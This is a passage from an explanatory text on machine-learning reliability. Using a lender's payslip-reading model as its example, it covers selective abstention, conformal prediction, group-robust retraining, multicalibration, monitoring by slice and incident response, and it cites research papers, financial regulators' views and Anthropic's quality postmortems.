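Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered less often. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases the model answered raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

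They explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At threshold τ, the model gives a right answer if the margin is at least τ, gives a wrong one if it is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. If F(τ) is the share of margins below τ, accuracy on the answered inputs is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Jones and colleagues prove that if a group's margins follow a symmetric curve of a common type, such as a bell curve, raising the confidence threshold raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. For example, if the bell curve is centred half a standard deviation below zero, accuracy is 31% when the model answers everything and 18% when it answers only if its confidence is at least one standard deviation.

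The reader's 68.5% shouldn't reassure the lender, because real margins are often lopsided. In two of the collections, including one of chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, but the group had a long tail of confident mistakes, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the model abstained more. A different way of estimating confidence gave similar results. Abstention helped every group when the researchers trained the models to do well on their worst group, but that training requires group labels.

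Later work has looked at which inputs get an answer as well as how accurate the answers are. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify photographs by comparing them with text, using a single confidence threshold chosen to give 80% coverage. The coverage gap is overall coverage minus coverage of the least-answered group. For photographs of water birds and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, this gap was 13 to 22 percentage points when confidence was measured as the difference between the two highest class scores. It fell to 4 to 6 points when confidence was measured as the highest score alone, although overall error rose by about 2 points.

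The second measure did worse on a collection of everyday objects in six settings, where it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did not reliably narrow the coverage gap. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to a confidence score evens out coverage, because the noise is unrelated to group membership. A new score is therefore worth using only if it leads to fewer errors than a noisy version of the old one with the same gap. For one of the three models, the highest score failed that test on everyday objects.

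Uneven coverage isn't always unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predicted students' answers abstained at almost the same rate for each gender, but on 15–18% of cases for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes this difference to the difficulty of the cases. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that handing uncertain cases to people is "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. For the lender's applicants, a withheld answer could lead to a correct reading or just a longer wait, depending on what staff do next.

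According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), most of these methods still depend on a confidence score or a threshold that somebody chose. The paper instead proposes abstaining for a subgroup when the data contain enough evidence to reject both a fixed "yes" and a fixed "no" for its members. This decision doesn't depend on the model's own confidence, but the method can't help with a property that the data don't record.

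### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, or a range, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. A 90% set would add nothing to the document reader, whose single answer is already right 97% of the time. Conformal prediction suits the income model better, because that model outputs an estimate. Suppose staff work out by hand what 999 past applicants could afford each month.

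1. Run the income model on these applicants, using incomes from the reader, and record how far each estimate is from the staff's figure.
2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 900th. Suppose it is £120.
3. For each new applicant, report the model's estimate plus or minus £120.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 999, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. In general, with *n* past cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the method uses the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and guarantees that

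P(truth is in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any model and any shape of error, which makes it attractive for products whose workings a customer can't see. But it is an average, with the same weakness as overall accuracy. If the range contains the truth for 92% of applicants with ordinary payslips and 52% of those with irregular ones, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%, exactly as promised. (Coverage here means how often the range contains the truth, whereas in abstention it means how often the model answers.)

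The guarantee also fails if the mix of applicants changes. If irregular payslips grew to 20% of the total, coverage would fall to 84%. Sahoo and colleagues cite recent evidence that conformal coverage can fail for particular classes after the inputs shift.

The remedy is to carry out the three steps separately for each group. The lender might need a range of plus or minus £120 for applicants with ordinary payslips and £500 for those with irregular ones. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, which holds even if the mix of applicants changes.

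Each group needs its own labelled cases. Nine are enough for a formal 90% guarantee, but that guarantee is an average over all the samples the lender might have drawn, and coverage based on one small sample can be far from 90%. The group's true coverage will probably be between 83% and 95% with 99 cases, and between 88% and 92% with 920.

The system also has to recognise the group when a new application arrives, so the lender can't give a guarantee for a group that nobody has identified. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual applicant without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are too wide to be useful.

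### Passing uncertainty to the next model

A range or a set of answers helps only if the next model can use it. Suppose the model that reads a payslip gives a 70% probability to an income of £1,800 and 30% to £2,400. If it passes on only £1,800, the risk model refuses the loan and the uncertainty is lost. Passing on the average, £1,980, is no better, because it matches neither reading of the payslip.

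The lender could instead run the later models on both incomes. If the resulting decisions differ, the payslip goes to staff. If they match, nobody needs to look at it. The threshold here is the lowest probability at which an alternative income stays in the set. A lower threshold sends more payslips to staff, but even a very low one doesn't help if the second job never appeared among the reader's alternatives.

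Conformal guarantees can be combined along a chain in the same way. Suppose the reader's set contains the correct income 95% of the time, and the income model's range, when calculated from the correct income, contains the truth 95% of the time. If the lender calculates a range for every income in the set and keeps them all, the result contains the truth at least 90% of the time, even if the errors aren't independent, because the two miss rates add up to at most 10%. The combined range gets wider with every model. It is often simpler to treat the whole chain as one model and apply the three steps to its final output, as in the example with 999 applicants, which covered the reader and income model.

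Following uncertainty through each step is much harder, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) shows for a chain of models from particle physics. Detectors record the points where particles deposit energy, and ACORN joins these points into tracks. A first model proposes links between points, a filter drops the unlikely ones, a neural network scores the rest, and fixed rules turn the scored links into tracks.

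If *X* is the filter's output and *Y* the network's, the variance of *Y* has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(μ(X)) + E[σ²(X)],

where μ(X) is the network's average output for a given *X*, and σ²(X) is the variance of its output for that *X*. The first part comes from the filter and the second from the network itself. (The paper's theory section attaches these labels the other way round, but its experiments measure the parts as described here.) For real networks nobody can write down μ and σ², so there is no formula that turns the filter's uncertainty into the network's. Péron and colleagues knew of no theoretical analysis of the problem for chains of deep-learning models.

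They estimated the uncertainty by running each model 100 times with a random tenth of the units in certain layers switched off, and measuring how much the output varied. About half of the network's combined uncertainty came from the filter. When the filter wrongly drops one link in a track, the network is likely to give the track's other links lower scores. Yet ACORN recovered the tracks of about 94% of particles, and that share varied by only about 0.05%.

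Uncertainty in the middle of a chain can therefore be a poor guide to uncertainty at the end. The lender should measure how often its loan decisions change, as well as how much the incomes vary. Even then, repeated runs reveal uncertainty only where their results differ, so if every run misses the second job, the measured uncertainty is zero.

The network's scores were also badly calibrated. The best cut-off for one step was 0.01. Someone reading the scores as probabilities would have chosen 0.5 and lost many true links. Recalibrating the scores and resetting the cut-offs improved the result only from 94.4% to 94.5% of particles. A later step can work well with poorly calibrated scores if someone has tuned it to them, so the lender should recheck its thresholds whenever a model changes.

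### Consistency checks

Confidence scores come from the same model that may be wrong, so independent evidence is more useful. One component can act while another checks for signs of trouble, which *Planning for Mistakes* calls the doer-checker pattern. If a model controls a train's speed, the checker might use a motion sensor to detect dangerous leaning in a curve and apply the brakes, without having to calculate the correct speed.

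The lender can compare the income the reader finds with the income the applicant entered on the form. If the form gives £2,400 and the reader finds £1,800, the difference is 25%. The lender could flag differences above 10%, or only those large enough to change the loan decision. This check catches many second jobs that the reader misses, whatever the reader's confidence score, but it fails when the applicant also lists only the main job.

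A consistency check between the income and fraud models would be much weaker, because both rely on the reader's figure. A second reader would help only on payslips that it doesn't misread in the same way as the first. The lender should also treat a mismatch as a possible misreading before treating it as a sign of fraud.

### Falling back to a rule

When a safeguard blocks an answer, the system needs another way to supply one. *Planning for Mistakes* describes graceful degradation, in which a system continues with reduced performance. For example, a train that loses one of its sensors runs more slowly and keeps larger safety distances. The lender could use the lower of two possible incomes and approve the loan if even that is enough.

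However, the rule should not refuse anyone. If the lender always used the lower income, it would wrongly refuse people with several jobs, so the fallback would fail on the same group as the reader. Whether a decision can be reversed also matters. An applicant can appeal a refusal if the lender provides a way, but the lender can't easily take back a loan it has paid out.

### Sending irregular payslips to staff

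The lender could send all 5,000 irregular payslips to staff, an average of 20 a day over 250 working days. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 40 minutes a day. The daily number will vary, but if applications arrive independently, it should stay between about 12 and 29 on 19 days out of 20.

Abstaining on the least confident 5% of answers would also send staff 5,000 payslips a year. If staff made no mistakes, they would correct 1,250 misreadings, only 250 of them on irregular payslips. If they read the irregular payslips instead, they would correct 1,575. At the harms assumed earlier (£40 for an ordinary payslip and £100 for an irregular one), reading the irregular payslips would prevent about £157,500 of harm a year, compared with £65,000 for abstention. A rule about a known weak slice can therefore prevent much more harm than a general confidence threshold.

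The difficulty is recognising the irregular payslips, since no field marks them. The simplest way is to ask applicants whether they have more than one employer or variable hours, but some will answer wrongly. Suppose a share *d* of the irregular payslips reaches staff, who misread 1% of them. The error rate on irregular payslips is then

0.01*d* + 0.315(1 − *d*),

which meets the lender's 2% limit only if *d* is at least 97%. It is therefore better to send doubtful cases to staff as well. If 5% of ordinary payslips went to them by mistake, that would add 19 a day. Together with the range check, the detector for unfamiliar inputs and abstention, staff would receive up to about 65 payslips a day, a little over two hours' work. A bank with 100 times as many applications would need about 30 people for the same work, if each spent seven hours a day on it.

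Staff may also rely too much on the reader's answer. If they see "£1,800" beside the payslip and accept three in ten of the reader's mistakes, about 470 wrong incomes a year will remain, affecting 9% of irregular payslips. The lender should have staff enter the income before they see the reader's answer. It can also mix in payslips whose correct income it knows, to measure how often staff are wrong.

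*Planning for Mistakes* warns that people are often poor monitors and that frequent prompts lead them to click without thinking. Checking all 400 payslips a day would take staff more than 13 hours, and their attention would probably slip because 97% of the reader's answers would be right. If they checked 20 irregular payslips instead, about six of the answers would be wrong, which would give them a reason to keep looking.

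### Regulators' doubts about human review

Banks and regulators call a person who checks or approves a system's output a "human in the loop". In 2026 several of them questioned how much protection this gives. In a summary of discussions with regulated firms, the Bank of England (2026) reported that agentic AI challenged the concept. Several firms wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems do.

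Members of a consortium that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority had a similar debate. The February issue of the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records one member's view that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time. These are the members' views, not the regulators' policy. However, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, considered overall accountability more important.

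The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still includes human oversight, as the tenth of its 12 practices. The FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says that the limits of human review at scale shaped the advice. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (June 2026) record that one workshop also listed a human in the loop among the features that can make generative AI easier to explain.

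These doubts apply most strongly to agents that act quickly across several systems, where a person may see only the final result. They apply less to having staff read 20 payslips a day, because each payslip contains the evidence, the work takes two minutes, and the lender can measure how often staff are right. The lender's three insurance-claims agents are harder to check, because a reviewer needs the original form and the doctor's letter to spot an invented date.

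Members of the Bank's consortium also worried that a kill switch, which shuts a system down in an emergency, could stop payments as well as the fault. The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it switches off the reader, staff will have to read 400 payslips a day, so it needs to decide beforehand who will read them and which applications can wait.

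## Repairing a blind spot and watching for new ones

Having staff read irregular payslips limits the harm but doesn't make the reader any better at them. The best repair depends on why the model fails, who can change it, and how many examples of the failure they have. Afterwards, somebody has to keep checking the slice, because a later change can undo the repair.

### Ways to repair a model

| Repair | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
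|---|---|---|
| Collect more examples or correct wrong labels | The slice is rare or badly labelled in the training data | Finding and labelling examples takes time |
| Reweight the examples | The training data contain varied examples of the slice, but too few to affect the average much | The model may memorise them |
| Train for the worst group | Developers know the groups and have labelled them | Average accuracy may fall |
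| Retrain only the last layer | The model has learned useful features but relies on the wrong ones | It can't supply features the model never learned |
| Correct the scores by group | Probabilities are too high or too low for some groups | The model learns nothing new about the input |
| Use a separate model for the slice | The slice needs a different method | The organisation has one more model to test and maintain |
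| Withdraw the model from the slice | Mistakes are costly and people can do the work | The cost continues for as long as the model is withdrawn |

The last two also require a way to recognise the slice when an input arrives.

Checking the labels is a sensible start, and reweighting is also easy to try. If 5% of the training payslips are irregular, counting each of them 19 times gives irregular and regular payslips equal total weight.

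The lender can try any of these on the income and risk models it built. To get the vendor to repair the reader, it can send examples of irregular payslips with the correct incomes.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied an alternative to ordinary training on the average loss, called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). It looks for the parameters θ that solve

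min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ; (x, y)) | g],

which means making the highest average loss ℓ in any group *g* as low as possible.

This objective often achieves little by itself. A large network can memorise its training data, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing for Group DRO to improve. The network can still fail on new examples from a small group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also limited memorisation, for instance by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the predefined group where the model does worst.

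| Task | Smallest group in training data | Ordinary training | Group DRO, standard settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was one to four points lower for the version stopped early than for ordinary training. Stopping early without the new objective reduced worst-group accuracy on the two image tasks, to 6.7% for birds and 25.0% for hair.

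Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups that developers list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of a population into groups contains at least one group that is risky to omit. If developers omit it, either the ordinary model is already optimal by the Group DRO objective, or some model that is optimal by that objective does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary model. They stress that this doesn't mean every omitted group suffers. The important groups can also change after training, as they did for COVID-19 patients when new variants emerged and people were vaccinated.

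Their own method, MARLA, does not use group labels. It takes a trained model and held-out examples, and weights each example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer and γ sets how strongly to emphasise failures. It then finds the directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary most in the model's features, and learns a small correction to the scores along those directions only.

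When the researchers also chose the settings without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. On intensive-care records, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%. On a register of heart patients, the gain was only 0.9 points, but two rival methods did substantially worse there than ordinary training. A repair can therefore make the blind spot worse if nobody can measure its effect on the affected group.

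### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines features from earlier layers to produce an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on pictures of birds, 95% of which showed the bird against the usual background for its type. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

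One remedy keeps the network's earlier layers unchanged and retrains the last one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the answer. This takes little computing power, and it works better with examples the network hasn't already trained on.

The method fails if the last layer no longer receives the necessary information. Networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They retrained a classifier on features selected from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. If a payslip reader never learned to detect a second employer, neither method is likely to help.

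### When the validation groups are tiny

Developers usually try several settings for a repair and keep the one that does best on validation data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (April 2026) tested how well this works when data are scarce. They compared five repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. In eight of the versions they used only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had only eight training and two validation images.

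If a group has two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A repaired model whose true accuracy on the group is 40% has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 settings with this true accuracy, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%.

The study found this kind of problem in practice. Where Delzer and Bender compared validation and test scores, the validation scores generally overstated how well the repaired models did, and they sometimes picked the wrong settings. One repair removes the misleading feature at a chosen layer of the network. In one version of the hair-colour task, validation favoured layer 1, but layer 6 gave the best test result. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had about a dozen validation images, the chosen setting scored 76.6%, and changing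 one part of it would have given 81.1%. (These scores are averages over the groups, with equal weight for each.)

The average test score across the nine versions was 64.7% before repair, 68.8% after last-layer retraining and 71.3% after Group DRO. A method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation reached 84.1%. It alters each image just enough to change the model's answer. If an expert judges that the correct answer has not changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

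This comparison favours the winner in some respects. The "expert" was another model that the researchers had trained on balanced data, and Bender had helped develop the winning method. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, most of which the models already classified correctly. Retraining did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and raised the score from 72.5% to 82.7%. A team with eight examples of a slice would probably gain more from collecting another hundred than from trying another repair method.

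The lender has 920 labelled irregular payslips. It could give the vendor half for the repair and keep the other 460 secret for the test. If the repaired reader scores 95% on those, the margin of error is about 2 points.

### Multicalibration

A repair can also correct a model's probabilities and leave the model itself alone. Multicalibration means that predicted probabilities match actual outcomes within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it for a prediction f(X) and an outcome *Y* that is 1 or 0. For every group *h* and every range of predictions *g*,

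|E[h(X) × g(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α × τ_h.

Here h(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and g(f(X)) is 1 if the prediction falls in the range. The left side is therefore the average gap between outcome and prediction for cases in both the group and the range, multiplied by the share of all cases that are in both. The tolerance is α, and τ_h adjusts it to the group.

Suppose the lender's reader assigns 97% confidence to every payslip. It is calibrated overall because 97% of its readings are right. For irregular payslips, the left side is 0.05 × |0.685 − 0.97|, or about 0.014, so the reader is not multicalibrated. Corrected scores would be 98.5% for ordinary payslips and 68.5% for irregular ones. The 97.5% threshold from the previous section would then send every irregular payslip and no ordinary ones to staff.

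The reader would still misread just as many payslips. The correction also needs some information that separates the two types.

### MCGrad at Meta

Older multicalibration methods require someone to define the groups. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that many engineers struggle to do this. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the groups automatically.

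MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of yes-or-no questions built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the original model's prediction as an extra feature, so they can find a region such as "under 25, with a prediction above 80%" where the predictions are too high. Correcting predictions in one region can make them worse in another, so MCGrad works in rounds, each starting from the previous round's predictions. It stops when another round would increase the loss on held-out data. If the first round would increase that loss, MCGrad keeps the original predictions.

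On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the next-best method, when tested on a very large set of automatically generated groups. On a short list of groups chosen by people, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad and 51% for the other method, although only the other method was given the list.

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, and the paper reports results for 147. On one platform, engineers used live traffic to compare it with Platt scaling, a simpler correction that applies the same curve to everyone. MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of 27 models, and those versions went into service. On a second platform, it lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models. In the median case, log loss fell by 1.4% and overall calibration error by 54%.

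Some models got worse. In a later round with 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad cases from the first round and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data. MCGrad handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and they also warn that it can do harm if the data drift after training.

The production figures are averages over each model's cases and are not broken down by group. They are good evidence that the method is practical at a large scale and usually improves a model's overall predictions. The evidence that it helps weak groups comes from the public datasets.

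### Monitoring the repaired reader

Suppose the vendor's repaired reader gets 95% of irregular payslips right and performs as before on ordinary ones. After testing and releasing it like any other update, the lender can expect about 250 misread irregular payslips a year, down from 1,575. The 5% error rate is still above the lender's 2% limit, so staff keep reading the irregular payslips they can recognise. To meet the limit, staff now have to read 75% of irregular payslips, compared with 97% before the repair.

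If the reader also processes the payslips that staff read, the lender can check its accuracy every day at almost no extra cost. Suppose that all 20 irregular payslips out of the day's 400 reach staff, and that a fault lowers the reader's accuracy on them from 95% to 80%. This adds 3 errors a day. Whether anyone notices depends on how much the daily count normally varies:

- Among all 400 payslips, the standard deviation is √(380 × 0.015 × 0.985 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.6 errors, so the rise is about 1.2 standard deviations.
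- Among the 20 irregular payslips, it is √(20 × 0.05 × 0.95), or just under 1 error, so the rise is about 3 standard deviations.

The alert for the slice also takes much less staff time, because staff don't have to check all 400 payslips. Staff correct the misreadings they see, but in practice the reader will process some irregular payslips that no staff member sees, and the alert protects the applicants who sent them.

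### When the right answer arrives late

The lender may not know for a year or more whether a borrower will repay. Until then it can monitor its risk model with a proxy, a measure that is available sooner and usually correlates with the real outcome. One proxy is the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. The lender should calculate the proxy separately for each slice and compare loans of the same age, since borrowers with newer loans have had less time to miss a payment.

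A useful proxy for the reader's accuracy is how often the income it extracts differs from the figure on the application form. This is available immediately for every applicant, but it can change for harmless reasons, such as a redesigned form that leads people to enter their pay before tax. A change in the proxy is a good reason to have staff label a few dozen payslips from the slice to check whether the reader has got worse.

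Staff should also read a small random sample of the remaining payslips, perhaps 20 a day, because it may include payslips from a blind spot that nobody has named and no alert covers. In a year, this would give the lender about 5,000 labelled payslips to search for new slices with high error.

### False alarms

Suppose an alert goes off when the reader gets at least 4 of the day's 20 irregular payslips wrong. At 95% accuracy this happens by chance on 1.6% of days, or about four times in 250 working days. If accuracy falls to 80%, the alert goes off on 59% of days, so the lender would wait 1.7 days on average for an alert.

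| Errors needed for an alert | False alarms a year | Average wait after a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 irregular payslips | 4 | 1.7 days |
| 5 of 20 irregular payslips | 0.6 | 2.7 days |
| 13 of all 400 payslips | 5 | 6 days |

Four false alarms a year are tolerable for one slice, since staff can reread a few payslips in ten minutes. With 20 slices there would be about 80 a year, and people might start to ignore them. Raising the threshold to five errors would cut the total to about 13 a year. The lender could keep the lower threshold for slices where mistakes do the most harm.

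A daily alert is poor at detecting a gradual decline. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the reader makes only one more error a day, but over four weeks of 100 irregular payslips each, it makes 20 more, or about 4.6 standard deviations. The lender therefore needs a monthly count as well. Because the number of irregular payslips varies from day to day, it is better to count errors per batch of 20 irregular payslips than per day.

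### Two incidents at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how software faults had degraded the answers of its Claude models for some users. On 5 August, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

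At first the fault could lower average accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Anthropic gives other reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the evaluations were noisy. Two other faults were active at the same time, with different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, where a test request can take the same faulty route as a customer's.

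Averages hide software faults like these just as they hide learned blind spots. The affected requests shared a server, but their wording might not have been unusual. Monitoring by slice should therefore also cover technical properties, such as the server and software version, which is possible only if the organisation records them.

A similar problem followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about its coding assistant and two related products to three separate changes. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers.

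Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. When engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions, and to use a more gradual release for any change that might reduce quality.

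Both investigations began because of users' reports, which staff at first found hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. The lender could make the complaints it receives more useful by recording the type of payslip and the reader's version with each one.

### Responding to a failure

The lender should also treat the irregular payslips as an incident, because its reader has misread them since its first day in use.

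1. **Contain the failure.** Send the affected payslips to staff, or go back to a version that handled them well, even if nobody knows the cause yet. Keep the inputs, outputs and version numbers, because the later steps depend on them.
2. **Notify the owners of downstream models.** Use the dependency graph and the access logs to find them. The owners need to know which payslips were affected, since when, and whether the incomes were usually too high or too low. They should stop training on the affected records until someone has corrected them.
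3. **Correct past decisions.** Run the repaired reader on the past year's stored payslips, and have staff check each one on which the two versions disagree. The repaired reader misreads only about 250 of the 5,000 irregular payslips, so it should correct at least 1,325 of the 1,575 that the old one misread. Checking those would take about 44 hours. Then rerun the later models on the correct incomes, using the versions in service at the time. If 40% of the corrections change the result, at least 530 decisions need another look. The lender can invite people it wrongly refused to reconsider, and offer easier terms to people whose loans turn out to be unaffordable.
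4. **Add the slice to the permanent tests.** Every new version of the reader should have to meet the limit for irregular payslips before release. The lender should replace the test payslips from time to time, particularly if the vendor may have trained on them, and record the weakness in the inventory. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic similarly added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, because one of the faults had put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers.
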